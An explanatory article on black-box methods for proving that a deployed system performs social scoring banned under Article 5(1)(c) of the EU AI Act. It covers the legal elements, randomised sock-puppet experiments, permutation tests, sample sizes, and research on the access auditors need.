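# Black-box methods for showing from outside that a deployed system performs social scoring

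## What the ban on social scoring requires someone to show

Under European Union law, social scoring means using an AI system to rate or sort people by their behaviour or personal traits, where those who come out badly are then treated worse in an unrelated part of life, or much worse than their behaviour warrants. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned it since 2 February 2025, for both public bodies and private companies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a municipality that uses an AI system to score how trustworthy its residents are, based on many small facts such as whether they volunteer enough, return library books on time, put their rubbish out on the right day and pay local taxes promptly. The municipality blacklists residents with poor scores, withdraws their benefits, imposes other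 serious penalties and watches them more closely.

The example is easy because the Commission made it up and could describe the inside of the system. A resident of such a town might know that her benefit had stopped and remember a late library book, but see nothing that connected the two. How far anyone can connect them without access to the model, its code or its documents depends first on what the ban requires.

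Most of the available guidance on that comes from the European Commission, whose reading does not bind any court. The Commission itself points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, and it offers its examples as indications only, since each case needs its own assessment. Practice has added little so far. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found in March 2026 that no authority had announced any action over social scoring. According to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the member states likewise had too few concrete cases to judge how well the Act's bans work. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(c) unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by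 the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The ban covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system to evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time". The system must base its score on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics", and the score must lead to worse treatment. That treatment must also occur in a social context unrelated to the one where the data arose, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or both.

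The ban applies only if all of its elements hold at once. The Commission groups them into three conditions, while the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse* (2025) counts five. The Danish text is more useful for designing a test because the agency takes one invented case and changes one fact at a time to see when the ban stops applying. In this case, a private landlord's system gives tenants and applicants a "social behaviour score" from 1 to 100, using data from social media, data brokers and records of who comes and goes late in the evening. The landlord automatically rejects applicants with low scores. Tenants with low scores lose some access to the shared laundry and the party room, and the landlord monitors them more closely.

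### The system and its score

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Because the definition requires inference, a clerk who adds up penalty points from a fixed list would probably fall outside the ban, even if the clerk treated residents just as harshly as an AI system would. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission published separate guidelines on this definition. The ban applies to both the provider, the body that supplies the system, and the deployer, the body that uses it. The Act also covers companies outside the Union if someone uses the system's output inside it. It does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

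The system must then evaluate or classify people. The European Commission accepts a number between 0 and 1, a ranking or a label as a score. In one of its examples, a tax authority sorts childcare benefit recipients it suspects of fraud into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", and the category counts as the score. "Evaluation" implies some judgement about a person, while "classification" is broader and can cover simply sorting people by age, sex or height. Scores for companies and other organisations are mostly outside the ban, but a school's score may be covered if it sums up the students' behaviour and directly affects them.

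In a variation by the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the landlord's system only gathers information and a member of staff weighs it. The agency concludes that the system would then no longer evaluate or classify anyone, so the ban would not apply. Rejected applicants would get the same letters in both cases, so outsiders could not tell from the letters whether the ban applied.

The two authorities do not quite agree on the phrase "over a certain period of time". The European Commission looks at the data, which must span a period, so a single rating from one narrow situation does not count. Its example is a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors feed a system that judges which migrants might try to abscond. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen looks at the assessment as well. If the landlord's system checked each applicant once, when they applied, and nobody updated or monitored the information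 afterwards, the agency would consider the check a one-off and therefore permitted.

This difference matters a great deal for outside tests because a tester can most easily get access at the point of application. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's list of banned practices, which includes a labour agency that scores unemployed people from an interview and an AI-based assessment to decide who gets support. The Commission warns against readings that would let operators get around the ban. A court would probably find that a one-time score drawing on years of somebody's history meets the condition, but that is a guess.

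The requirement that the score rest on social behaviour or personal characteristics excludes very few systems. The European Commission counts volunteering, paying debts, using services and obeying traffic rules as social behaviour. Personal characteristics range from ethnicity, health and income to the type of car someone drives. They can be known (supplied by the person), inferred (derived by the system from other facts) or predicted (estimated by the system from patterns), though inferred and predicted characteristics may be less accurate and so harder to defend as fair. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen assumes that most AI systems that assess people will meet this condition. An outsider still has to find out which behaviour or characteristic the system used, because the ban's other conditions depend on it.

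### From the score to the treatment

The worse treatment must result from the score. The AI system's output must play a large enough part in producing the score, and the score must play a large enough part in the decision, but neither has to be the only cause. The European Commission would still apply the ban where an official combines the AI-generated score with her own assessment of further facts, provided the score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision. The ban can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, so a public authority is not exempt merely because it obtained a creditworthiness score from a private company.

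Where no harm has happened yet, the Commission requires less. A plausible causal link can exist if the system is intended to produce the adverse outcome or is capable of producing it, because the ban covers putting a system on the market as well as using it. This also means that a case doesn't need a victim. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials, which are often public. If a vendor advertises tenant scores based on social media activity, the advertisement is some of the evidence, although it cannot establish that the product works as advertised.

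The threshold for bad treatment is low. "Detrimental" treatment involves some harm, but treatment is "unfavourable" if a person simply fares worse than others because of the score. An authority that selects someone for extra fraud checks has treated her unfavourably even if the inspectors find nothing and she loses no money. According to the European Commission, rewards can also count, since giving some people preference in housing or employment support leaves less for everyone else.

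The treatment also doesn't have to fall on a group that discrimination law protects. The ban could cover unfairness to people who play loud music or shop late at night, whatever their age, sex or ethnic origin. An audit therefore can't rule out social scoring by finding no gap between ethnic groups. Finding a gap isn't enough to show social scoring either, though the gap may be unlawful under other rules.

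The last element distinguishes the ban from a general rule against harsh scoring, and an accuser can satisfy it in either of two ways. One is to show that the data came from social contexts with no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation. In the European Commission's examples, a tax authority picks returns for inspection partly by taxpayers' social habits or internet connections. A welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. A life insurer sets premiums using spending data obtained from a bank.

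Several of these systems also use relevant data. The tax tool uses income and property, and the labour agency considers age and education alongside marital status and chronic illness. An outsider therefore gains little by learning that a score is mostly sensible. She has to isolate the variable that does not belong and then find out where it came from. These are separate tasks, because a test might show that late payments lower a score without showing whether the deployer learned of them from its own accounts or from a data broker.

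The other way is to show that the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. The European Commission weighs how severely the treatment affects the person, including her fundamental rights, against how grave her behaviour was, and also considers fairness and social justice more generally. Treatment with no legitimate aim is unjustified. The municipality with the library books falls under this test, as does an agency that profiles families to find children at risk and removes children after lapses as small as a missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine. Evidence can establish what happened to the family and perhaps what triggered it, but a court still has to judge whether the response was disproportionate, because testing can't settle that.

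The two ways can overlap. The Commission considers that both apply when an authority uses applicants' internet connections, family status or level of education to look for fraud in student housing grants, because these indicators seem neither relevant nor justified.

### Scoring that stays lawful

Plenty of scoring meets all the early elements of the ban and is still legal. *Recital 31*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, protects lawful evaluation of people "for a specific purpose" under Union and national law. Anyone who accuses a system of social scoring has to rule out this kind of evaluation, but the cases the Commission treats as lawful often look much like the banned ones from the outside.

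Credit is the clearest example. A lender may score customers on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, if it follows consumer protection law. The European Commission's list of unacceptable practices includes a credit agency deciding on housing loans by unrelated personal characteristics. Both refuse some applicants, who see only the refusal. In credit, however, a statute settles part of the question for an auditor. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders from taking information from social networks or using special categories of personal data, such as health data, when they assess creditworthiness. If a test showed that social media activity affected such a decision, an auditor would not need to argue from first principles about which contexts are related.

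Some fraud detection is likewise allowed and some is banned. Companies may look for financial fraud in transactions, service metadata and a customer's past history, so long as those sources are objectively relevant and the consequences are proportionate. Public authorities may also check benefit claims with relevant data that they collected lawfully, but they may not treat an internet connection or a spouse's ethnic origin as evidence of fraud. An insurer may raise a driver's premium because a device in the car records speeding, if the increase matches the added risk. Both the data and the premium concern driving, whereas bank spending and life insurance concern different activities.

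User ratings, such as the stars passengers give drivers on a car-sharing platform, aggregate human opinions and need not involve AI. They could become part of social scoring if the platform combined them with other information and used an AI system to evaluate drivers on the combined data, provided the other conditions were also met. Because the stars are easy to see, an auditor might examine only those and miss a second, hidden score.

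Ordinary targeted advertising is also lawful when it uses relevant data such as users' preferences, complies with consumer, data protection and digital services law, and does not lead to disproportionate treatment. The European Commission gives exploitative and unfair differential pricing as an example of disproportionate treatment. It also allows a shopping platform to offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, on the ground that everyone else keeps the standard process. It is not obvious how this fits with the point that rewards for some can be unfavourable treatment of others, though presumably the difference is how much the others lose.

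The clearest example is the lawful variant given by the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, in which the landlord's system decides only who may borrow the party room, using each tenant's record of cleaners' reports, noise complaints and damage to the furniture. This case still involves an AI system, a score, a period of time and a refusal. But the agency finds no breach, because the data are closely related to the decision and the consequence is mild. An auditor who had shown everything except where the data came from could not tell this landlord from the banned one.

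### Profiling and black-box audits

An outsider will therefore often find profiling before social scoring, and may find only profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things like work performance, economic situation, health, interests, reliability or movements. The Court of Justice has held that a German credit score was profiling, and most of the lawful systems above would qualify too.

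EU law regulates profiling without banning it outright. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground for profiling, may not reuse data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and faces limits on fully automated decisions. The AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring and access to public benefits, and always treats a system on that list as high-risk if it profiles people. High-risk systems are subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments postponed many of those duties until 2027 and 2028. FPF stresses that scoring that falls short of the ban must still comply with the GDPR. An audit that shows profiling but not social scoring may therefore still support a complaint, though not one about social scoring.

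A black-box audit tests a system using only its inputs and outputs, without access to the code, the model or the internal documents. The auditor may submit her own inputs and compare the results, or collect results that other people have already received and look for a pattern.

Journalists do this work to document a practice that a company or an agency will not discuss. Academic researchers want to measure how a system behaves and how often. Unions act for members whose shifts, pay or accounts depend on a platform's software, and campaign groups look for evidence to put before a regulator or a court. The market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the AI Act) can demand internal material, and the provider and deployer must then justify the system, but a test from outside can help the authority decide where to use those powers. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that people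 who deal with scoring systems, responding to a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority, wanted independent audits and ways to challenge a score because transparency alone does not guarantee fair outcomes.

Worse treatment is the element of the ban that the affected person can usually see. The other elements mostly concern what happened before the decision reached her. The table lists what an outsider would have to observe to show each element.

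| Element of Article 5(1)(c) | What an outsider would have to observe |
|---|---|
| An AI system, on the market or in use | Signs that software infers the result, as opposed to a clerk or a fixed list of points, and the identity of the provider or deployer |
| Evaluation or classification of people | A number, rank or label attached to a person or group, or a pattern of outcomes that is hard to explain without one |
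| Over a certain period of time | Outcomes that respond to a history of conduct, or a score that changes as the record grows |
| Social behaviour, or known, inferred or predicted traits | A difference in outcome that depends on a particular behaviour or trait, with other factors held equal |
| A score that leads to worse treatment | Worse treatment of people with worse scores, and grounds for thinking that the score contributed to it; for a system that has not yet harmed anyone, evidence of what it is intended to do or can do |
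| Treatment in an unrelated context | Which data the system used, where those data arose, and the lack of an apparent connection with the decision |
| Or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | What behaviour set off the treatment, how severe the treatment was, and whether it served any legitimate aim |

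## What inputs and outputs alone can prove

Most of those elements depend on whether a fact about a person changes how a system treats her. Suppose a tenant pays her rent late for several months, and an insurer later quotes her an unusually high premium. If the late rent raised the premium, she has evidence that her behaviour counted against her, perhaps in an unrelated context. An outsider can investigate by sending the insurer applications and comparing the offers. Computer scientists have worked out much of the mathematics that partly determines what those offers can prove.

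### Use of information as a cause

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, studied how to find out what websites do with information about their visitors. They worked mainly on Google's advertising, where an analyst has no access to the program, cannot reset it to an earlier state, and can control only some of the inputs and see only some of the outputs. Anyone who tests an insurer from outside is in much the same position.

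They started from noninterference, a standard definition in computer security. A system has noninterference for a piece of information if changing that information, with all other inputs held fixed, never changes what the observer sees. Where chance plays a part, the probabilities of the different outputs have to stay the same. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system violates this definition exactly when the information has a causal effect on the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. Whether an insurer uses rent history is therefore the same kind of question as whether a drug kills mice, and it calls for the same kind of experiment. (Some of these researchers later automated the method in AdFisher, a tool for testing Google's ads.)

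Ideally, the tester would submit the same applicant twice, once with late rent and once without, but the insurer may remember the first application. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes the same obstacle in audits of recommendation feeds, where an auditor sees only what happened to the accounts she ran. The tester can instead use many accounts and assign late rent to some of them at random. If she opened all the late-rent accounts on Monday and the others on Tuesday, a price change overnight would look like an effect of late rent. Random assignment makes such a coincidence unlikely and lets her calculate its probability.

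The accounts must be interchangeable before the draw, and afterwards only the late rent may differ systematically between the groups. The second condition is easy to break. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, auditors who use sock puppets (fake accounts with a chosen identity) usually script a whole type of person, so the account's stated traits and its behaviour change together. The comparison then measures a mixture of the two. If a tester scripts an "unreliable tenant" who also fills in forms at three in the morning, she won't know whether the insurer penalised the late rent or the hour.

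Collecting offers that real customers received would avoid the scripting but would introduce confounders, meaning other differences between customers that could explain the result. To avoid confounders, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of language models that pick hotels for users, used invented hotels with randomly assigned attributes. In scraped recommendations, an attribute such as a hotel's rating is confounded with demand, quality and how the owner lists the property.

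Even a well-run experiment can attribute an effect only to the whole system behind an offer, not to one part of it. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Google might pass a visitor's details to an advertiser, whose response then changes the ads. Google and the advertiser together would be using the information, even though Google's own software might not be. An insurer could likewise be acting on a score it bought, and the tester couldn't determine from the experiment which company was responsible.

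### Eight accounts and an insurer

Suppose the tester opens eight identical accounts and gives four of them, chosen at random, a history of late rent. All four get a worse offer, and none of the other four does.

To judge this result, she assumes that late rent makes no difference. The four unlucky accounts would then have received the worse offer anyway, and the draw happened to pick exactly those four. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four accounts from eight, and only one matches what she saw. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if late rent makes no difference, is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05. People often misread such a p-value as a 1.4% chance that the insurer ignores rent history.

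This calculation is a permutation test. It assumes only that the draw was random, and nothing about how the insurer sets its prices. Tschantz and colleagues recommend it partly because it still works when accounts affect one another, as the browsers in their experiment did. In one run, browsers running alone collected 37 different ads, while browsers running alongside seven others collected 25. The more familiar chi-squared test assumes that accounts are independent. The researchers made 20 comparisons between groups of browsers they had treated identically. The chi-squared test showed a significant difference in 12 of them, while each permutation test showed one in a single comparison, as expected with a 5% threshold.

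A test with eight accounts leaves no room for exceptions. If one late-rent account had received the normal offer, five of the 70 draws would have matched at least as well, and the p-value would have been 0.071. The p-value would have been the same if every late-rent account had received the worse offer but one clean account had received it too.

Real insurers are rarely so consistent, because plenty of other things affect their decisions. Say the insurer refuses 20% of ordinary applicants and 30% of otherwise similar applicants with late rent. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% level needs, in each group, about

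n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

accounts, or 580 altogether. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the middle bracket measures how much refusals vary by luck. Since the gap is squared, small effects get expensive quickly. To tell 25% from 20% she would need nearly 1,100 accounts per group. A tester who can manage only a few dozen will find blunt effects and miss the rest.

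She also has to decide in advance what she is looking for. If she tests 20 traits that make no difference, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, provided the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. Eight accounts per trait can't reach that threshold, because their lowest possible p-value is 0.014. Twelve accounts split six and six can, because there are 924 ways to split them, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/924, or about 0.001.

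This problem is worse for social scoring than for ordinary discrimination, because the tester has no short list of protected traits to work from and might have dozens of candidates. Tschantz and colleagues suggest using a pilot study to decide what to measure. They also warn against trying several statistics on the same data and reporting only the best one. The pilot accounts should not count towards the final result, because the tester used them to choose her hypothesis.

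### Why a clean result does not clear the insurer

Tschantz and colleagues proved that no black-box test can establish with certainty that the insurer ignores rent history, even if both groups get the same offers. Strictly speaking, no test can establish with certainty that the insurer uses it either. Any sequence of offers the tester sees could have come from a system that would have made the same offers whatever she sent, or from one that would have reacted to an application she never tried.

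Statistics helps with only one of these problems. If late rent is assigned at random, a system that ignores it is very unlikely to favour the clean accounts repeatedly, so the tester can make the evidence for use as strong as her budget allows. The permutation test assumes no use and can measure only the evidence against that assumption. To rule out use, she would have to try every possible history with every possible way of measuring the response. The insurer might react to late rent only when the tenant is under 25, only after a third late payment, or only when the policy comes up for renewal.

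Tschantz and colleagues' experiments show how easily a black-box test can miss a difference in a system's outputs. In each of 20 runs, five browsers visited car websites while five sat idle, and then all ten collected ads. Counting the car-related ads each browser received revealed a significant difference in 18 of the 20 runs, but checking the same data only for whether each browser received any such ad revealed a significant difference in none.

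Effects can also take time to appear. The researchers sent one browser to websites popular with women and another to websites popular with men, and checked the page where Google displayed what it had inferred about each user. Google assigned a gender to both browsers only after more than 30 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have found nothing. Since the ban concerns evaluation over a period of time, slow effects may well be common in the systems it covers.

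Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black box unless the auditor adds assumptions. Black-box methods can find failures but can't show that there are none.

A test that finds no difference is still useful. If the insurer refused 20% of applicants in both groups of 290, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6.5 to +6.5 percentage points, making a large average effect of late rent on that kind of applicant implausible. A regulator deciding where to look next might reasonably give the insurer lower priority, though she would have learnt nothing about the effect of noise complaints or library books.

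### Why an effect is not yet a score

The eight-account result would be the same if the insurer's price list contained the line "add 15% for any late rent in the past two years". Such a rule involves no inference or wider judgement about the applicant, so it would fall outside the ban. A tester therefore wants to know whether the insurer turns the late rent into something more like a score before making the offer.

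*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) examines the closely related problem of detecting when a system infers a sensitive trait and acts on it. Its main example is a retailer that advertises baby products to customers who have bought things like prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion. Pregnancy is not one of the system's inputs, but the purchases stand in for it. The retailer could disguise this by sending the same ads to customers who are not pregnant and never look at ads. This would remove the statistical link between pregnancy and the ads, but the system would still infer who was pregnant.

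Datta and colleagues wrote down four properties that a sensible definition of such use ought to have:

- A system uses a trait if the trait is an input that changes the output.
- Replacing that input with a calculation that predicts it perfectly does not end the use.
- Adding an input that the system ignores makes no difference.
- A system does not use a trait if its inputs are statistically unrelated to the trait.

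They proved that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can satisfy all four. Their own definition requires the text of the program, because applying it means finding an intermediate calculation that closely tracks the trait and influences the final output.

The theorem concerns sensitive traits, so it doesn't strictly cover scores, but a score is also an intermediate calculation and presents the same difficulty. In principle, a programmer could replace any score and cut-off with a table that lists the decision for every possible applicant. The two systems would decide every application identically, so no outside test could tell them apart. At most, a tester can find a pattern that a score explains more simply than a plain rule does.

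The patterns below are inferred from how scores work. Nobody appears to have tested them on a system known to keep a social score.

If several behaviours feed into one number, good conduct in one area can make up for bad conduct in another. Suppose an insurer adds two points for late rent, one for a noise complaint and one for a parking fine, subtracts one for volunteering, and refuses anyone with two or more points. The table compares this score with a rule that simply refuses late payers.

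| Applicant's record | Points | Decision under the score | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late rent | 2 | Refused | Refused |
| Late rent, volunteering | 1 | Accepted | Refused |
| Noise complaint | 1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Noise complaint, parking fine | 2 | Refused | Accepted |
| Noise complaint, parking fine, volunteering | 1 | Accepted | Accepted |

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, an audit of hotel recommendations, used a conjoint design. It varied the attributes of each option randomly and independently over thousands of trials to estimate how much each attribute changes the chance of selection. A tester could vary applicants' records in the same way to look for social scoring, but would also need to compare particular combinations of attributes, because volunteering changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

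A list of exceptions could reproduce the table, but it would get longer with every behaviour added. A more serious alternative explanation is a fixed points list that a clerk adds up by hand, which produces exactly the same trade-offs without any AI. A model that predicts insurance claims from relevant data and discards the prediction after each quote also produces them. Trade-offs are therefore good evidence that something adds the behaviours together, but weak evidence of what that something is.

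**Outcomes that move together.** A stored score may affect several decisions at once, and here there is a theorem to borrow. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, were concerned with psychological questionnaires, whose users often treat the answers as signs of one hidden quantity such as life satisfaction. In the usual model, each answer equals the hidden quantity multiplied by a constant of its own, plus random error. If something affects the answers only through the hidden quantity, then

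(effect on answer 1) / (constant 1) = (effect on answer 2) / (constant 2)

and likewise for every other pair of answers. When VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to a life satisfaction scale and later deaths, the result was strong evidence against a single hidden quantity.

A landlord's system might use one hidden score to set both a tenant's deposit and her waiting time for repairs. Suppose late rent raises her deposit by €200 and lengthens her wait by four days. If a single score produces both effects, a noise complaint that raises the deposit by €100 should lengthen the wait by two days. If the complaint leaves the wait unchanged, a single score can't be the whole explanation.

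Two departments that read the same file and applied their own rules might also make both outcomes worse, but they would have no reason to keep the ratio between the two effects the same for late rent, noise complaints and parking fines. A constant ratio across many unrelated behaviours is probably the best sign of a score that an outsider could find. The ratio could also be constant without a score if one outcome causes the other, for example if the repairs office puts tenants with large deposits at the back of the queue. The tester should therefore choose outcomes with no administrative connection.

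The test is better at rejecting a single score than confirming one, but even a rejection doesn't prove that no score is used. The proportions hold for outcomes that rise steadily with the score, so a simple cut-off can break them. They also break if the landlord considers the score together with the tenant's raw record, though the ban would still apply if the score played a large enough part.

A score can keep harming someone after the behaviour has stopped, but so can a rule that covers the past two years or a plain record that nobody has deleted. Lasting effects alone therefore mainly show that the system retains past information, which may help show that the evaluation meets the requirement to cover a period of time.

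Correcting the record would be more informative. If a landlord withdraws a mistaken report of late rent and the insurer's offers stay worse, something derived from the report has probably survived, though the insurer may simply have kept a copy of the report itself. The gender experiment avoided this guesswork because Google's settings page displayed the stored label. An outsider who can obtain the label or number directly, from an app or in reply to a data access request, has much stronger evidence than one who has to infer it from offers.

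### What more access would add

Casper and colleagues doubt that outside testing is enough for an audit. They object that black-box auditors can't study a system's components separately, so a tester sees the insurer's decision but can't examine the score on its own. They also argue that the auditor's choice of queries can bias the result, and that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

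"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, data and details of how the system was built and used. For social scoring, documents about the data may well matter more than the model, because an auditor can't normally tell from the model's internal numbers where the data came from.

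Their criticism applies less to a tester who has one behaviour in mind and assigns it at random. Much of their paper concerns rare failures that are hard to find by trial and error in large general-purpose models. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a more favourable view. They regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. It also works for any type of model, and auditors can easily repeat their queries.

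Neither paper measured how much each kind of access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did so in experiments published on 25 November 2026. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors, and varied three things:

- how much of the audited model a probe could see, from its final prediction, through the raw number behind the prediction, to its internal layers
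- how many queries the probe had to work with
- how much computing power it had, measured by the size of the probe

They repeated each combination 64 times with different random starting points and data.

In one task, the probes estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have gaps of different sizes. Each probe saw between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs that an auditor can already see.

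In another task, the probes had to detect manipulated answers. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and imagined a developer who sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input. They measured the chance that a probe would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. On average, access to the raw number behind the prediction added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Detection therefore depended on access, although these gains together bring the average only to about 0.7.

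| Audit task | More computing power | More queries | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap (fall in average error) | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting manipulated answers (success with predictions only: about 0.50) | Little gain beyond the smallest probes | Gains up to about 100 queries, once the probe sees more than predictions | 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 from successive levels, with almost nothing from the middle layer |

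A tester who wants to know whether late rent changes an insurer's offers would probably learn more from submitting another few hundred applications than from reading the source code, because the offers are outputs. Whether the insurer keeps a score, however, is a fact about the system's internals. These conclusions are extrapolated from toy classifiers with five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues found that results can fail to carry over. In a further task on large language models, probes that detected one kind of lie almost perfectly (0.99) averaged only 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data.

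In their fairness experiment, the researchers also drew the probes' queries from the same population on which they measured the true gap. Outside auditors often can't do this because they don't know who a company's customers are. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) showed in *P2NIA* how badly this lack of knowledge can mislead an auditor.

When an auditor tests a system with invented profiles, the error in the fairness gap she measures can be as large as the statistical distance between the invented population and the real one. The proof uses a model that treats two groups alike except among people with a certain characteristic. Nobody in the real population has that characteristic, so the true gap is zero. If 10% of the auditor's profiles have it, she measures a gap of 0.10.

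They also tested a realistic case. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then audited it for differences between men and women using data from other American states. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were wrong by about 0.13 on average. A common rule of thumb tolerates a gap of up to 0.2, and an auditor applying it to data from Nebraska, Utah or four other states would have reached the wrong conclusion. More queries would not have helped. In a further experiment with randomly composed profiles, the estimates settled on a wrong value as the sample grew.

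Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company release a privacy-protected dataset that mimics its customers and the model's decisions about them. This requires the company's cooperation, which someone investigating social scoring can hardly count on.

This problem affects the eight-account experiment less, because the experiment shows only that late rent worsened the offers made to those eight accounts. The problem becomes serious only if the tester also estimates how many real customers are affected, or how severely. Her evidence might matter even if few customers resemble her accounts, since the Commission thinks the ban also covers systems that are merely capable of producing the harmful outcome.

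### Whether auditors get the same answers as everyone else

All of this assumes that the insurer treats the tester's accounts like its customers' accounts. A company may recognise an audit and respond to it differently. Cen and Alur see an advantage in black-box audits because the results are bound to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the auditor reaches the system that customers use.

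*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines audits run through a special interface that the company controls. A company could give compliant answers there while using a discriminatory system on its customers. An auditor who relies on that one source can't detect the deception, which fits the results of Goyal and colleagues, who did about as well as guessing when they had only predictions. The remedy is to compare the answers with a trusted independent source, such as results that real users have received. The two sources don't have to match exactly, because the auditor can allow statistically for ordinary differences between them.

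Tschantz and colleagues note that Google might likewise behave unusually towards fake accounts if it suspects them of probing. They conclude that an effect found this way would still be real, though perhaps not typical. A company under suspicion also has more reason to hide an effect than to invent one, so this risk casts more doubt on a test that finds nothing than on one that finds an effect. Real users' results can show that customers fare differently from test accounts, but they can't replace the experiment, because customers' histories weren't assigned at random. Customers who paid their rent late may also drive older cars or live in places with more burglaries.

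## Fake accounts with a controlled history

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor creates fake accounts, decides what each one does over days or weeks, and checks whether the system treats them differently because of it. This lets her assign histories at random, which she can't do with real customers.

Suppose a company runs a games site and an online shop under a single login, and an auditor suspects that the shop gives worse return terms to people who play casino-style games. She might proceed like this:

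1. She opens 40 accounts that look alike to the company and records the return terms each one gets.
2. She draws lots. Twenty accounts will play casino-style games for an hour every evening, and the other twenty, the controls, will play word puzzles at the same hour.
3. The accounts play for a month and do nothing else.
4. She checks the return terms every few days and compares the two groups with a significance test.

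KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from a Slovak research institute that audits TikTok and YouTube Shorts, explains that researchers open accounts partly by hand because platforms may require a working phone number or email address, or set puzzles to block bots. The control accounts also need to be active. If they were idle, a difference in treatment might only mean that the shop treats all gamers worse.

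It also helps to check that the system has registered the history. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), the researchers had their accounts search for and watch partisan channels, then looked at the recommended videos to see whether TikTok had inferred each account's politics. They then compared how TikTok ordered comments for the different groups. Without the check, finding no difference could have meant either that TikTok doesn't use politics to order comments or that it hadn't yet inferred the accounts' politics.

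This design suits two elements of the ban that are hard to test from outside. One is the "period of time". The accounts start blank, so the auditor can watch their treatment change as the record grows, which a single test application can't show. If the casino players' return terms get worse in the third week while the controls' stay the same, the shop is reacting to accumulated conduct. That would fit both the Commission's reading of the phrase and the stricter Danish one.

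Fake accounts also help to establish the "unrelated context", which depends on where the company got its data. The auditor knows where a fake account's behaviour took place because she carried it out there and nowhere else. If playing casino games changes the account's return terms at a shop, information about the games has reached the shop. A court would still have to decide whether games and returns are unrelated.

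### AdFisher and Google's ads

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) reported 21 experiments with AdFisher, software that automated this kind of audit for Google's advertising. Its puppets were fresh copies of Firefox, with no history or cookies, which the software steered from page to page. The researchers could run only ten puppets at a time, so they worked in blocks of ten and randomly assigned half of each block to the treatment. They compared puppets only within the same block, so that changes in the ads over time wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

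AdFisher trained a classifier to tell from an agent's ads which group the agent belonged to, so the researchers didn't have to guess in advance which ads would differ. It then tested the classifier on agents left out of the training. If the treatment made no difference, the classifier should be right about half the time.

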